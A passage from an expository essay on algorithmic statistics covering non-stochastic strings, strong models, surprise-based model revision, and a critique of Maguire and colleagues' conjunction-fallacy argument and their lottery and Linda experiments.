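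The search can save thousands of bits while moving to a worse model because the code describes the tree inefficiently. A short program could generate the tree from the two properties, so nearly all of its 14,800 bits are superfluous. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a step cannot worsen the fit if the bits it saves exceed the superfluous bits in the old model's description by more than a logarithmic margin. The step in the example saves about 14,270 bits, fewer than the roughly 14,750 that are superfluous if the tree takes little more to specify than the four-state automaton. Nobody can compute the number of superfluous bits in general, since that would require knowing the shortest program for the model.

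(The paper's other example cannot occur. It splits a string of n bits into thirds and gives the middle third a complexity of 4n/9, which is more than a string of n/3 bits can have.)

Adriaans and Vitányi acknowledge considerable evidence that learning grammars by compression works on some real data. They infer that these successes must depend on special properties of the languages or the data. A researcher who stops a search early therefore knows an upper limit on the deficiency from the description length, but cannot be sure that the current model fits better than the previous one.

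### Strings without a good simple model

The peculiar string in the last column of the first table is antistochastic: its structure function stays as high as the halving law allows until the model is as complex as the string. Such strings show that some data are non-stochastic, meaning that they are not typical of any simple model. The existence theorem says that for some constant c and every length n, if

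i + α < n − c log n,

then there is a string of n bits that is not typical, at threshold α, of any model with a complexity of at most i bits.

The proof uses an antistochastic string x with complexity slightly above i. Any model of at most i bits gives a two-part description of at least n bits, although K(x) is only about i, so every such model has an optimality deficiency of at least about n − i. If one of them had a much smaller randomness deficiency, the counting argument would produce a model no more complex and with an equally small optimality deficiency, which is impossible. With n = 1,000 and i = 400, every model of up to 400 bits leaves a deficiency of about 600 bits.

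For any i up to n, every n-bit string x has a model that takes about i bits to specify and in which the deficiency of x is at most about n − i. One such model is the group that contains x when the list of all n-bit strings is cut into 2^i equal groups. Specifying the group takes about i bits, and the bound on the deficiency holds because the position of x in the group takes only n − i bits.

An older proof by Shen, from 1983, gives weaker bounds but shows more about what the strings are like. Consider all sets that have complexity at most i bits and at most 2^(i+α) members. Together they cover at most 2^(2i+α) strings, so if 2i + α is less than n, some n-bit string is left over. Let x be the first such string. A computer can find x if it knows which program of up to i bits runs longest before halting, because all the sets have appeared by the time that program finishes. So x has complexity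 about i. But any model of at most i bits that contains x must have more than 2^(i+α) members, so the deficiency is at least about α. The string is hard to model because specifying it requires knowing how long to wait for other programs to halt.

Alexey Milovanov discovered that antistochastic strings can also be restored after many of their bits are erased. Suppose such a string has 2,000 bits and a complexity of 1,000. Any 1,000 of its bits are enough to restore the whole string, given a hint whose length is of order log n, where n is the length of the string.

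### Why such data are unlikely to turn up

Non-stochastic strings provably exist, but we may never come across one. In the simplest case, the data is a random draw from a simple model p. Large deficiencies under p are then rare, so the outcome is almost certainly typical of p and therefore stochastic.

A short program that halts on every input, such as one that sorts a record or discards half of it, also cannot turn stochastic data into non-stochastic data. Let F be such a program and let x be typical of a simple model p. If we apply F to outcomes drawn from p, the results follow a new model that takes at most K(F) more bits to specify than p. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the deficiency of F(x) under this new model exceeds that of x under p by at most K(F) plus a constant.

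The condition that F always halts is essential. The shortest program for a non-stochastic string is itself an incompressible string, and so is typical of the simple model that treats all strings of its length alike. Running it produces the non-stochastic string. This leaves the possibility that a computer fed with coin tosses will hit on such a program. For strings of n bits, the probability that a randomised program prints one with no good model of up to i bits is at most 2^−i multiplied by a power of n. ("Good" means a deficiency of order log n.)

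Levin's explanation for this is that non-stochastic strings contain a great deal of information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually halt. Suppose x has a complexity of k bits. A computer runs all programs of up to k bits in parallel and lists the strings they print, in order of appearance. The full list has about 2^k strings. Suppose about 2^(k−s) of them come after x. Two things follow:

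- If we cut the list into blocks of about 2^(k−s) strings, x lies in a complete block. There are about 2^s blocks, so the block takes about s bits to specify and x takes another k − s. The total is k, so the block is an optimal model of s bits.
- Someone who has x can run the computer until x appears. At that point she knows the final length of the list to within about 2^(k−s), which gives her about the first s binary digits of a number with k digits. Knowing the whole number would tell her when every program of up to about k bits that will ever halt has done so.

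If s is small, x has a simple optimal model. If x has no optimal model simpler than s bits, x contains about s bits of information about the halting problem.

Random programs seldom produce information about any fixed string u. Suppose knowing u would shorten the description of x by d bits. Then, by the coding theorem, the universal a priori probability m(x) is at most about 2^−d times m(x|u), the probability of x when the machine is also given u. The values of m(x|u) add up to at most 1, so all such strings x together have probability at most about 2^−d. Taking u to be the number that encodes the halting information gives the bound for non-stochastic strings.

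These results assume that the strings have a known length. Vovk removed this assumption in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026) and found that the conclusion then depends on whether the models are probability measures or finite sets. With probability measures, the probability of a non-stochastic outcome still falls roughly as 2^−i. With finite sets, it falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, and above any high level of complexity, non-stochastic outcomes make up at least a fixed fraction of the total probability.

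The two kinds of model differ, for example, on a string of N irregular bits, where N is itself an irregular number with 300 binary digits. The string is typical of a set only if the set has about the right size, so the description of the set has to include most of the information in N, which takes about 300 bits. A probability measure can spread its probability over all possible lengths, which moves the information in N from the model part to the data part. So the reassurance holds when the models are probability measures, but anyone using finite sets needs to fix the length first.

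In a companion paper, also from 2026, Vovk let the permitted complexity of the model grow with the complexity of the data. If set models may have up to a tenth of the complexity of the data, the total universal probability of data that have complexity above a and no good model falls as 2^(−a/10), up to a constant factor. If the limit is instead twice the logarithm of the data's complexity, this probability falls more slowly, roughly as an inverse power of a. The two papers are consistent because the first fixes the limit on the model's complexity in advance, regardless of how complex the data are.

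The bounds cover every process that a computer with a source of random bits can imitate. Whether they apply to nature is a philosophical question. Vovk suggests extending Cournot's principle to say that we should not expect any physical process to produce an outcome in a pre-specified set of small universal probability, though he calls this extension very speculative. If we accept it, we can conclude that complex data from physical processes will have comparatively simple models.

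### Optimal models that contain only halting information

The blocks in Levin's argument are themselves models, which Vereshchagin and Shen call standard descriptions. They are constructed by writing the number of strings with complexity at most m as a sum of powers of two, then cutting the list of these strings into blocks of those sizes, largest first. For each model of x, there is a standard description that is about as simple or simpler, gives a total length that is about the same or shorter, and is easy to compute from the original model. By the formal criteria, these blocks and pieces of them are the only models needed.

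A standard description of x with complexity i bits contains the same information, up to logarithmic terms, as the number of strings with complexity at most i. This number does not depend on x. If the structure function drops steeply to the line K(x) − i, every minimal sufficient statistic contains this same information. These results weaken the idea that the model part of a description captures the regularities in the data.

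Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an old sound recording, digitised along with the noise from its dust and scratches. Two recordings of different music could have minimal sufficient statistics that contain the same information, and that information would concern which programs halt. They write that this "looks like a failure", since one would hope that the statistic describes the music and the general character of the noise, and that the data part contains the individual scratches.

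Levin's explanation makes the result less surprising. A string whose simplest optimal model takes i bits already contains about i bits of halting information, and the model consists of exactly those bits. An ordinary recording is very unlikely to contain much halting information, so its simplest optimal model would contain almost no information, and the music and the scratches would both be in the data part.

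More complex optimal models do not reliably separate structure from noise either. For an irregular string of n bits, the set of all strings that share its left half is an optimal model, and so is the set of all strings that share its right half. Each set takes n/2 bits to specify, but the two descriptions contain unrelated information. The two deficiencies give no reason to prefer either set, even if the left half is music and the right half is noise.

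### Strong models

One proposed fix is to require that a short program can compute the model from the data x and that the program halts on every input, not only x. Nikolay Vereshchagin called such models strong. As Banerjee explains, a strong model is essentially one class in a simple classification of all n-bit strings. For example, the set of strings with the same first 500 bits as x is strong, because a program can read the first 500 bits of any string. By contrast, the obvious program for finding a standard description waits until x appears in a list, so it would run forever on a string that never appears.

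Milovanov proved that the condition can separate natural models from artificial ones. His example is a string like the second one in the table of structure functions, with a peculiar half y followed by an irregular half. The set of all strings that begin with y is a strong, optimal model of 500 bits. Standard descriptions of about the same complexity and size are also optimal, but none of them is strong if the string is long enough.

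Strong models also make the removal of noise more consistent. Suppose two models are optimal for the same data, and one of them is both strong and as simple as an optimal model can be. A short program that always halts can then compute this model from the other one, so someone who has found a more complex optimal model can remove the remaining noise without going back to the data.

But some strings, which Vereshchagin called strange, have good models but no good strong ones. One such string is 3,000 bits long and has a complexity of 2,000 bits. It has an optimal model that describes it in two parts, 1,000 bits for the model and 1,000 for the data. Yet all its strong models simpler than 2,000 bits give a total description of about 3,000 bits, even if the program that computes the model from the string can be up to 1,000 bits long. (These figures leave out logarithmic terms.) Someone who accepted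 only strong models would consider the string antistochastic.

Strange strings are rare among all strings of a given length. A random draw from some sets is almost certain to be strange, but the known sets of this kind are complex. It is also unknown whether a model that is simplest only among the strong optimal models is always easy to compute from the other strong ones.

In 2026, Banerjee examined a narrower range of models, those that come from symmetry. Two strings belong to the same class if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. If the group consists of all rearrangements of the positions, each class contains all the strings with a given number of ones. These classes are the models that described the hundred coin tosses. If the scientist may choose any group of permutations of the strings themselves, symmetry imposes no restriction, because every set of strings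 is a class under some group.

Restricting the groups makes a search more manageable but excludes some good models. One natural choice is to allow only linear transformations, which preserve the bit-by-bit addition of strings. Banerjee shows that some strings have an optimal model that takes almost no bits to describe, while their simplest optimal model from linear symmetry is about as complex as the string itself. He also proves, more generally, that any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. If such a search fails, the data have little symmetry of the type considered, but they may still have a very simple model.

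## Revising the model after a surprise

An observer who keeps receiving data needs a rule for changing models. In 2014, Maguire and colleagues based such a rule on the surprise threshold and the shortest description. After seeing the outcomes d₁ to dₙ, their learner proceeds as follows.

1. She holds the simplest model that is optimal for the data so far and of which they are typical. Call it pₙ.
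2. When the next outcome arrives, she checks whether its randomness deficiency under pₙ exceeds α. If it does, the outcome is surprising.
3. She collects more data, in case the surprise was a fluke.
4. If the discrepancy remains, she moves to a new model that fits the enlarged record.

The paper defines pₙ for every n but describes updating the model only after a surprise, and these two rules can lead to different models. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in each of ten batches of 100 tosses. For each batch alone, the fair-coin code is still slightly the shortest, so no batch looks surprising. For the whole record of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a code that first states the number of heads needs 976 bits, while the fair-coin code needs 1,000. A learner who updates only after a surprising batch would still believe the coin is fair, even though a biased-coin model already gives a shorter description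 of the whole record. She should therefore recompute her model from time to time even if nothing has surprised her.

### When more data make a surprise fade

The 2014 paper illustrates the third step with the example of crumbs on a floor that spell out "YOU ARE BEING WATCHED". The observer should first look at the rest of the floor. If many other crumbs lie there without any pattern, the overall randomness deficiency is smaller, according to the paper.

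This is right if the observer noticed the patch because it stood out from the others. A description of the floor must then identify the patch that contains the pattern, which takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 patches. The same applies to the repeated lottery draw. Describing it as a repeat saved a little under 23 bits, but if the record contains a million draws from around the world, identifying the repeat takes 20 bits, and almost nothing remains to explain.

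Data that arrive after the surprise have much less effect on the deficiency. If a supposedly fair coin gives thirty zeros in a row and then 970 irregular tosses, the repeating-block code described earlier needs 3 bits for the zeros and 971 for the rest. It therefore saves 26 bits on the full record, compared with 27 on the zeros alone. In general, independent new data can lower the deficiency of the whole record by at most a constant, because a program can print the surprising part from its short description and then decode the rest with the model's own code. Surprise per bit of observation, the normalised measure that Maguire and colleagues adopted in 2019, does fall sharply, from 0.9 to 0.026.

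However, new data can eliminate the rival explanations. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time makes the result 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. If the next 100 tosses give 50 heads, the factor for all 200 tosses is 0.97. The hypothesis that the coin was biased for the first 100 tosses and fair for the next 100 still has a factor of 7.5, but it takes more bits to state. The observer can reasonably call the surprise a fluke when no simple rival predicts both the old data and the new.

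### Subjective information and subjective probability

If she does change her model, Maguire and colleagues measure the change by the length of the shortest program that prints the new model when given the old one. For a move from p to q, they define

subjective information = K(q\*|p\*),

subjective probability = 2^−K(q\*|p\*),

where the asterisks denote the shortest programs for the two models. A revision that takes 20 bits has a subjective probability of about one in a million. The authors reason that if a model predicts reliably, large revisions to it should be rare. They hope to avoid the problem of the unknown measure by asking instead about the observer's own way of updating, which stays fixed. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, describe being surprised as the repeated experiment. The relevant question is how often an observation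 forces this observer into a revision of this size.

An advantage of the definition is that small repairs to a model have short descriptions. Suppose a weather model takes 10,000 bits to state, and changing one of its parameters takes 10. Stating the repaired model from scratch would again take about 10,000 bits, but stating it as a change to the old model takes 10 plus a constant. As a result, two observers with the same data may move to different models because they started from different ones.

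The name "subjective probability" is misleading, though, because the values do not form a probability measure over outcomes. An unsurprising outcome leaves the model unchanged, and the program that copies the old model has a small constant length, so every such outcome gets a value near 1, which the paper rounds to exactly 1. For 100 tosses of a fair coin and α = 10, more than 99.9% of the 2^100 possible sequences are typical, and their values add to roughly 10^30.

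The numbers 2^−K(q\*|p\*) sum to at most 1 over the new models q, because the programs that print these models form a prefix code. The numbers are therefore weights on changes of model. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026, first published in 1984) defines a universal measure of this conditional kind, whose total weight stays bounded whatever input the machine receives.

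The weights also don't measure how often each revision will happen. If it takes 10 bits to get from a fair coin to one that always lands heads, the subjective probability of that revision is about 1 in 1,000, but a fair coin has only a 2^−100 probability of producing the hundred heads that might prompt it. The weight behaves more like a prior probability that someone has swapped the coin, which is closer to what people have in mind when they wonder about a rigged lottery.

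The weights also do not reflect how much the observer's predictions change. Moving from a fair coin to one that always lands heads changes the predictions completely, yet the new model is very easy to state. Moving to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5173 hardly changes the predictions, but it takes 13 bits to specify the four decimal digits, plus a constant. Replacing any elaborate model with a fair coin takes only a constant number of bits, so giving up everything the observer knows counts as a small revision.

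### A bound on false switches

Maguire and colleagues give no proof that large revisions are rare. One can reconstruct a version of the claim that holds by adding a rule about when the observer may switch. Suppose that p is her current model, and that on seeing x she moves to q only if

q(x)/p(x) ≥ 2^(K(q|p) + α).

The longer the new model's description, the better it must explain the data.

Now suppose p is true, so that any switch is a mistake. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then an e-value, the basic example that Chugg and colleagues give, because its average under p is a sum of values of q and so at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 2^(K(q|p) + α) with a probability of at most

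2^−(K(q|p) + α).

This is the chance of a false switch to the particular model q. Adding up the chances for all possible q gives

2^−α · Σ 2^−K(q|p) ≤ 2^−α,

by the Kraft inequality. With α = 10, the observer wrongly adopts a given 20-bit revision with a probability of at most one in a billion, and makes any false switch at all with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The subjective probability thus appears as one factor in an upper limit on the chance of a mistake. It is no longer supposed to be the chance of the outcome.

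The observer may choose q after seeing the data, because the rule already includes a penalty for specifying it. She also does not need to know K(q|p), because she can use the length of a description she has found, and a longer description only makes the rule stricter.

Taking logarithms shows how the rule relates to the shortest description. The observer may switch if

−log p(x) ≥ K(q|p) − log q(x) + α,

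that is, if stating q as a revision of p and then encoding x with q saves at least α bits compared with the old code. Such a description is also a program for x given p, up to a constant, so x must have a randomness deficiency of at least about α. Conversely, any x whose deficiency exceeds α by more than a constant permits a switch to the point mass on x. The alarm and the rule therefore agree, but the model that the rule permits may be worthless for prediction. Maguire and colleagues distinguish between detecting a surprise and resolving it, and an outcome for which only the point mass qualifies is one that the observer has detected but not resolved.

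The rule is cautious when applied to 100 coin tosses. The rivals are again the 101 models that fix the number of heads, each of which takes 6.7 bits to specify. With 70 heads, the net saving was 8.7 bits, so the observer switches if α is 5 but not if it is 10. At α = 5, she switches whenever there are at least 67 heads or at most 33. A fair coin gives such a result about once in 1,100 series, far less often than the guaranteed limit of 1 in 32.

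This caution delays the revision. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the average saving reached 10 bits after 344 tosses in the earlier table, which assumed that the observer already had the 60% model in mind. If she must also use 6.7 bits to specify that percentage, she needs about 570 tosses. Chugg and colleagues note that if q is the true source, no e-value against p grows faster on average than this ratio, so the delay comes from the bits needed to specify q and from α.

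Like the running total of evidence described earlier, the bound remains valid when the observer checks the data repeatedly, provided that she applies the rule to the ratio for the whole record since she adopted p. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Richard Royall's remark that a researcher who keeps looking for strong evidence for his pet theory over a correct rival will probably be "eternally frustrated".

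After a switch, the observer has to start counting again with new data, because she chose q to fit the old data and they are no longer a fair test of it. If q is true, the chance that she ever abandons it is then at most 2^−α. But the argument doesn't show that q is true. It may only be less wrong than p, in which case the next surprise should lead to another revision.

### The conjunction theorem

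Maguire and colleagues use their learner to challenge the conjunction rule, a basic rule of probability. Under this rule, "it will rain and the wind will blow" cannot be more probable than "it will rain", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. People often break the rule. In the best-known example, a question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people think Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

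The theorem states that, for independent trials with a computable model p and any surprise threshold α, some conjunction A of outcomes is typical of p even though a part B of A is surprising. A leaves the model unchanged but B does not, so A has a higher subjective probability than B. The paper concludes from this that the conjunction effect is not a fallacy.

Their proof constructs B from a typical record:

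1. Take a long typical record of n trials, each with one of m possible results.
2. Some result s must occur at least n/m times. Let l be the number of times it occurs.
3. Gather these occurrences into a new string x, which consists of s repeated l times.
4. If s has probability 2^−c, the code for p needs cl bits for x. A program needs only s and the number l, which takes fewer than 3 log l bits once l is large.
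5. Since cl grows much faster than 3 log l, the difference exceeds α for a long enough record. So x is surprising, although the record it came from is typical.

Suppose we have a typical record of 100 coin tosses with 50 heads, and x is fifty heads in a row. The fair-coin code needs 50 bits to encode x, but "fifty heads" is a very short description of it.

The paper claims to give a conjunction that is subjectively more probable than "either of its constituents", but it proves this for only one of them. The same method works for the other, since the leftover tosses form a row of fifty tails, which is just as surprising. If one removes all the sixes from a record of die rolls, only five faces remain possible, so each remaining roll takes 0.26 fewer bits to encode.

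### Why the part only looks surprising

The calculation is correct for fifty fresh tosses that all land heads. But the conjunction contains a hundred tosses from which someone has picked out the heads, and the proof does not account for this selection.

To state B as part of A, we have to specify which tosses it covers. There are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 positions out of 100, so naming them takes 96 bits. The event "these fifty tosses all landed heads" has a probability of 2^−50, but its description is 46 bits longer than the 50 bits it would save. Counting the bits needed to describe a pattern chosen after the fact also prevents false alarms from other descriptions.

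The cost of choosing exceeds the saving for every such record, apart from terms that grow only logarithmically. If a result has probability f and occurs about fn times in n trials, gathering its occurrences saves −fn log f bits. Naming their positions takes about

−fn log f − (1 − f)n log(1 − f)

bits, and the second term is always positive. For 100 sixes in 600 rolls of a die, the saving is 258 bits and the positions take 385.

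The instruction "keep the heads and delete the tails" is very short, but it also changes the probabilities. It reduces any record to a string of heads, so only the length of the string is uncertain. A hundred fair tosses contain exactly fifty heads with a probability of 8%, so getting a string of fifty heads this way carries 3.7 bits of surprise, which is too little to be alarming. It is a mistake to judge the selected tosses by a measure for unselected ones.

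| What the observer describes | Code length under the correct measure (bits) | Description (bits) | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record of 100 tosses | 100 | About 100 | None |
| The tosses at fifty named positions, all heads | 50 | 96 | None |
| The result of deleting the tails, fifty heads | 3.7 | A few | None |
| Fifty fresh tosses, all heads | 50 | A few | Nearly 50 bits |

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves the general theorem behind these figures, that randomness is conserved. When a computable function processes data, the deficiency of the result, measured against the function's own output distribution, exceeds that of the original by at most the function's complexity. Levin also proves a related result, that processing x cannot increase the information it contains about another object y. Sorting the tosses of a fair coin into heads and tails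 likewise reveals nothing about the coin.

In 2018 Maguire and colleagues gave a shorter example, in which HHHH has a larger deficiency than HHHHTT. The part is the first four tosses, so no bits are needed to specify a choice of positions. But with so few tosses the difference depends entirely on the description language, and it does not grow. If a hundred heads come before a hundred irregular tosses, a program can print the heads and copy the rest, which saves nearly 100 bits on the full record. A surprising beginning can belong to a typical whole only if the surprise is within a constant of the threshold, or if specifying where the beginning ends takes many bits.

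### The conjunction rule and learning

The paper also argues more generally, without relying on the proof, that classical probability assumes independent outcomes and so leaves no room for learning. In everyday life, people learn from what they observe, and on this view the conjunction rule does not apply.

However, a single probability measure can describe learning, as the Bayesian treatment of the rigged lottery showed. Suppose a coin is fair with probability 99.9% and has two heads with probability 0.1%. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50.05%. After ten heads in a row, the chance that the coin has two heads is 51%, and the chance of heads on the next toss has risen to 75%.

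The conjunction rule still holds. Let B be "the first ten tosses land heads", which has a probability of about 1 in 500, and let A be "the first ten tosses land heads and the eleventh lands tails", which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000. B makes the observer suspect a two-headed coin, while A proves that the coin is fair, which is the model she began with. The conjunction A therefore calls for less revision than B, even though it is about four times less probable.

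No choice of weights could reverse this order, because every outcome in A is also in B. Each model therefore gives A at most the probability it gives B, and so does any weighted average of the models. The rule therefore holds even when the right measure is unknown. Its usual justification does not require a known measure either. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a psychological study of probability judgements, explains that where no objective probability exists, one can still check whether a person's estimates are consistent with one another.

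Maguire and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that a bet on a conjunction will never pay out as often as a bet on one of its parts. They answer that people bet only when everyone has the same information, and that those who know less use their judgements only to make decisions for themselves. But such decisions have the structure of bets. A doctor might have to choose between two treatments, one that works whenever a patient has a certain disease and one that works only if the patient also has a fever. The first will help at least as many patients as the second, however little she knows about the disease.

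### Questions that change the listener's model

The paper is more convincing on how people understand a question. It points out that conversation is mostly an exchange of information, and that nobody would stay friends for long with someone who spent hours describing dice rolls. A listener who hears that Linda is a bank teller may infer that she has settled down since her student days. If the listener hears that she is also a feminist, they may infer that she has not changed much, and so picture a different woman.

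A listener has model p_B after hearing only B, and model p_A after hearing only A. Probability theory does not require p_A(A) to be at most p_B(B), since the conjunction rule compares events under the same measure. If one person rates A and another rates B, each may be consistent even though the conjunction A gets the higher number. This defence is weaker when people read both descriptions before answering, as they did in the version that gave Tversky and Kahneman their best-known result. These people have the same information when they judge each option, so they should be able to use one model for both.

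They may still hear "Which is more probable?" as "Which would surprise you less?" or "Which fits better with what you know?", and the feminist bank teller is a sensible answer to either question. *Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011), by Dessalles, quotes Tversky and Derek Koehler's observation that "probability judgments are attached not to events but to descriptions of events". The study of probability judgements mentioned above reports that the frequency of the error depends partly on how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. Even if a person correctly judges that the conjunction would require a smaller change in her picture of Linda, she would be wrong to conclude that it is more likely to be true.

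## Experiments on whether people judge likelihood by compressibility

The defence of the Linda answer depends on the claim that people judge likelihood by how well an outcome fits their model, not by its probability under that model. In 2014 Maguire and colleagues tested this claim in two experiments with students in Maynooth, Ireland, one using lottery numbers and the other using the Linda problem.

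### Picking out the real lottery ticket

In the lottery experiment, the researchers bought two tickets with randomly selected numbers for the Irish National Lottery, in which players choose six numbers from 1 to 45. They showed 130 students each ticket's numbers among four other sequences and asked them to rank the five by how likely each was to be the real ticket. The researchers did not tell the students where the other four sequences came from.

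In fact a computer had searched through random sequences for ones that a simple code could describe more briefly than the ticket. The code records the step from each number to the next, starting from zero.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| +1 | 2 |
| Same step as the one before | 2 |
| +2 or +3 | 3 |
| +4 | 4 |
| +5 | 5 |
| +6 | 6 |
| +7 or +8 | 7 |
| +9 to +40 | 8 |

For example, the sequence 10, 32, 33, 35, 39, 45 has the steps 10, 22, 1, 2, 4 and 6, which take 8 + 8 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 31 bits. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has six steps of 1, which take 12 bits. A code suited to the fair lottery takes 23 bits for either sequence.

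The two real tickets took 31 and 30 bits. Each was shown with four other sequences, with lengths of 15–18, 19–22, 23–26 and 27–29 bits. One of the shortest was 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12.

In one set, 64% of the students ranked the real ticket first, and in the other, 66% did. Guessing would give 20%. The correlation between rank and code length was 0.965.

### How surprising a real draw can be

The step-size code is a prefix code, so the bound on large deficiencies applies to it. The sequence 1 to 6 saves 11 bits compared with the uniform code, and the probability that a fair draw saves at least that much is at most 2^−11, or about 1 in 2,000. The exact probability is 1 in 8,145,060, because no other draw has a code that short. A single draw of 1 to 6 would just exceed a surprise threshold of 10 bits.

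Maguire and colleagues also applied the code to 624 real draws from six years of the Irish lottery. The average length was 30.9 bits, about 8 bits more than the uniform code needs. The most compressible draw, 2, 4, 32, 34, 36, 37, took 20 bits, only 3 fewer than the uniform code, so no draw came near a threshold of 10. Under the bound, up to one draw in eight could save 3 bits.

The code misses patterns that people would notice. It needs 18 bits to describe 40 to 45, six more than for 1 to 6, because the first step is large. The doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 takes 26 bits, so it does not count as compressible. The code also could not detect the repeated draw in Bulgaria, because it describes one draw at a time. Maguire and colleagues think other codes would probably give similar results, but they report only this one.

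### What the lottery experiment shows

The paper takes 20% as the score of someone who applies classical probability, since a fair lottery produces all sequences equally often. But the students had to decide which of five sequences came from the lottery, and the answer depends on how the other four were produced. If all five had been random draws, nobody could have beaten 20% on average.

An ordinary Bayesian would also have picked the real tickets. Suppose she thinks that one sequence is a fair draw and that the others come from a source that favours small and repeated steps. This source produces each sequence with probability proportional to 2^−L, where L is the sequence's length under the step-size code. The probability that a sequence is the ticket is then proportional to 2^L. If the five lengths are 31, 28, 25, 20 and 16 bits, she ranks the sequences in that order, from most to least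 likely to be the ticket, and gives the longest an 88% chance.

Her calculation fits the results better than randomness deficiency does. The ticket and the sequences of 23–26 and 27–29 bits all take at least as many bits as the uniform code, so none has any measurable deficiency and all three should look equally typical. Students who responded only to deficiency would have had to guess among the three, and about a third would have found the ticket, but about two-thirds did. The Bayesian can separate the three because a sequence that the patterned source would rarely produce is evidence for a fair draw. This comparison assumes that the students noticed roughly the patterns that the code captures. If they saw more structure in 10, 11, 22, 23, 24, 27 than its 25-bit code captures, deficiency could explain their choice too.

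The correlation of 0.965 also overstates how closely individual students' rankings followed code length, because it describes averages over all the students. For the first ticket, the sequences they ranked first had an average code length of 28.2 bits, and those they ranked last averaged 18.4. If everyone had ranked strictly by code length, the averages would have been 31 and at most 18. The reported averages imply a correlation of only about 0.6 for individual rankings. The experiment also used just ten sequences, so a simpler cue, such as how tightly the numbers cluster, might explain the ranking equally well.

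The experiment measured how briefly a code could describe the outcomes, rather than subjective probability as the paper defines it, which depends on the number of bits needed to turn an old model into a new one.

### What people infer about Linda

The Linda experiment came closer to measuring a change of model. Maguire and colleagues removed the words "single", "outspoken" and "very bright" from the original description and told each of 106 students either that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The students estimated the probability that she has each of the three missing traits. To disguise the purpose, the researchers also asked whether she plays golf, is dyslexic or suffers from anxiety.

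| Trait | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 47% | 64% | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Outspoken | 77% | 80% | Not significant |
| Very bright | 59% | 63% | Not significant |

The two groups were estimating different conditional probabilities, and a single probability measure can make these unequal. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that classical probability could apply only if the groups gave the same ratings. For example, 100 bank tellers might fit the description, 25 of them active feminists. If 16 of the feminists and 31 of the others are single, then 47% of all the tellers are single and 64% of the feminists are. A measure based on these counts matches the students' ratings exactly and obeys the conjunction rule, since there are four times as many tellers as feminist tellers.

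The result supports the more modest claim that the added detail changes how people picture Linda. But the theory requires "bank teller" alone to change people's original picture more than the detailed version does. The ratings cannot show whether it did, because the experiment had no control group that heard neither outcome. The students also did not judge which version was more probable, so the experiment cannot show whether those who changed their picture most were the ones who would have broken the conjunction rule.

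Tversky and Kahneman found a correlation of 0.98 between people's rankings of probability and their rankings of how well each outcome matched a stereotype. Maguire and colleagues suggest that the similar correlation in the lottery experiment may mean that matching a stereotype and lacking randomness deficiency are closely related, but two high correlations from different tasks are weak evidence for this.

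### Randomness as evidence about the source

Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had by then spent more than a decade on a Bayesian account of the same judgements. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, proposed that when people call an outcome random, they are assessing how strongly it points to a random source:

randomness of x = log [ P(x|random) / P(x|regular) ].

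P(x|regular) is the probability of x averaged over the patterned sources a person considers possible. The formula for a coincidence is the same, but with the ratio inverted.

Such judgements are hard even for an ideal observer. Suppose the only alternative to a fair coin is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Eight heads in eight tosses favour the biased coin by 28 to 1. Four heads, the strongest evidence for a fair coin, favour it by only 2.5 to 1, because a biased coin can easily produce four heads too. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, discuss people's errors in judging randomness from this statistical point of view.

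If P(x|regular) is the universal a priori probability, the formula gives randomness deficiency, a measure of how compressible x is, with its sign reversed. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues start from this version but reject it as a description of how people judge randomness, because it counts every pattern that a program can generate. These include patterns that nobody would recognise in coin tosses, such as the binary digits of π.

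Older data also conflict with the idea that people judge randomness by compressibility alone. Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold asked 97 people to rate the randomness of sequences of 21 tosses. A fair coin changes between heads and tails about 10 times in such a sequence, but people gave the highest ratings to sequences with about 14 changes. Those sequences are slightly more compressible, because once the number of changes is known, specifying a sequence with 14 changes takes 16.2 bits, compared with 18.5 bits for one with 10. The Bayesian account can explain these ratings if people expect regular sources to produce streaks more often than alternation, since frequent changes then count as evidence for chance.

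To test more directly which patterns matter, Griffiths and colleagues asked 40 students to classify 128 sequences of eight coin tosses as random or not. Half saw each sequence all at once, and the rest saw it one toss at a time. Those who saw whole sequences responded to symmetry (as in HHHTTHHH) and to duplication. Those who saw one toss at a time responded to duplication, but allowing for symmetry did not significantly improve the fit to their answers. K(x) does not depend on how x is presented, so it cannot explain this difference. Limited memory can explain it, because checking for symmetry requires recalling the tosses in reverse order.

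They also compared their model, which is built around repetition, symmetry and duplication, with a measure based on the output of every Turing machine with five states and two symbols, a small-scale version of the universal a priori probability. For whole sequences, this measure's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the students' answers, compared with 0.83 for their model. For tosses shown one at a time, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.75. Their model has more adjustable parameters, but it still did better on criteria that penalise extra parameters. People seem to respond to a short list of patterns, and a general measure of compressibility predicts their judgements only loosely.

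### When a pattern is only a coincidence

Compressibility alone also doesn't determine what someone should believe about a pattern she has noticed. In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (2007), Griffiths and Tenenbaum define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the current theory, but not necessarily enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

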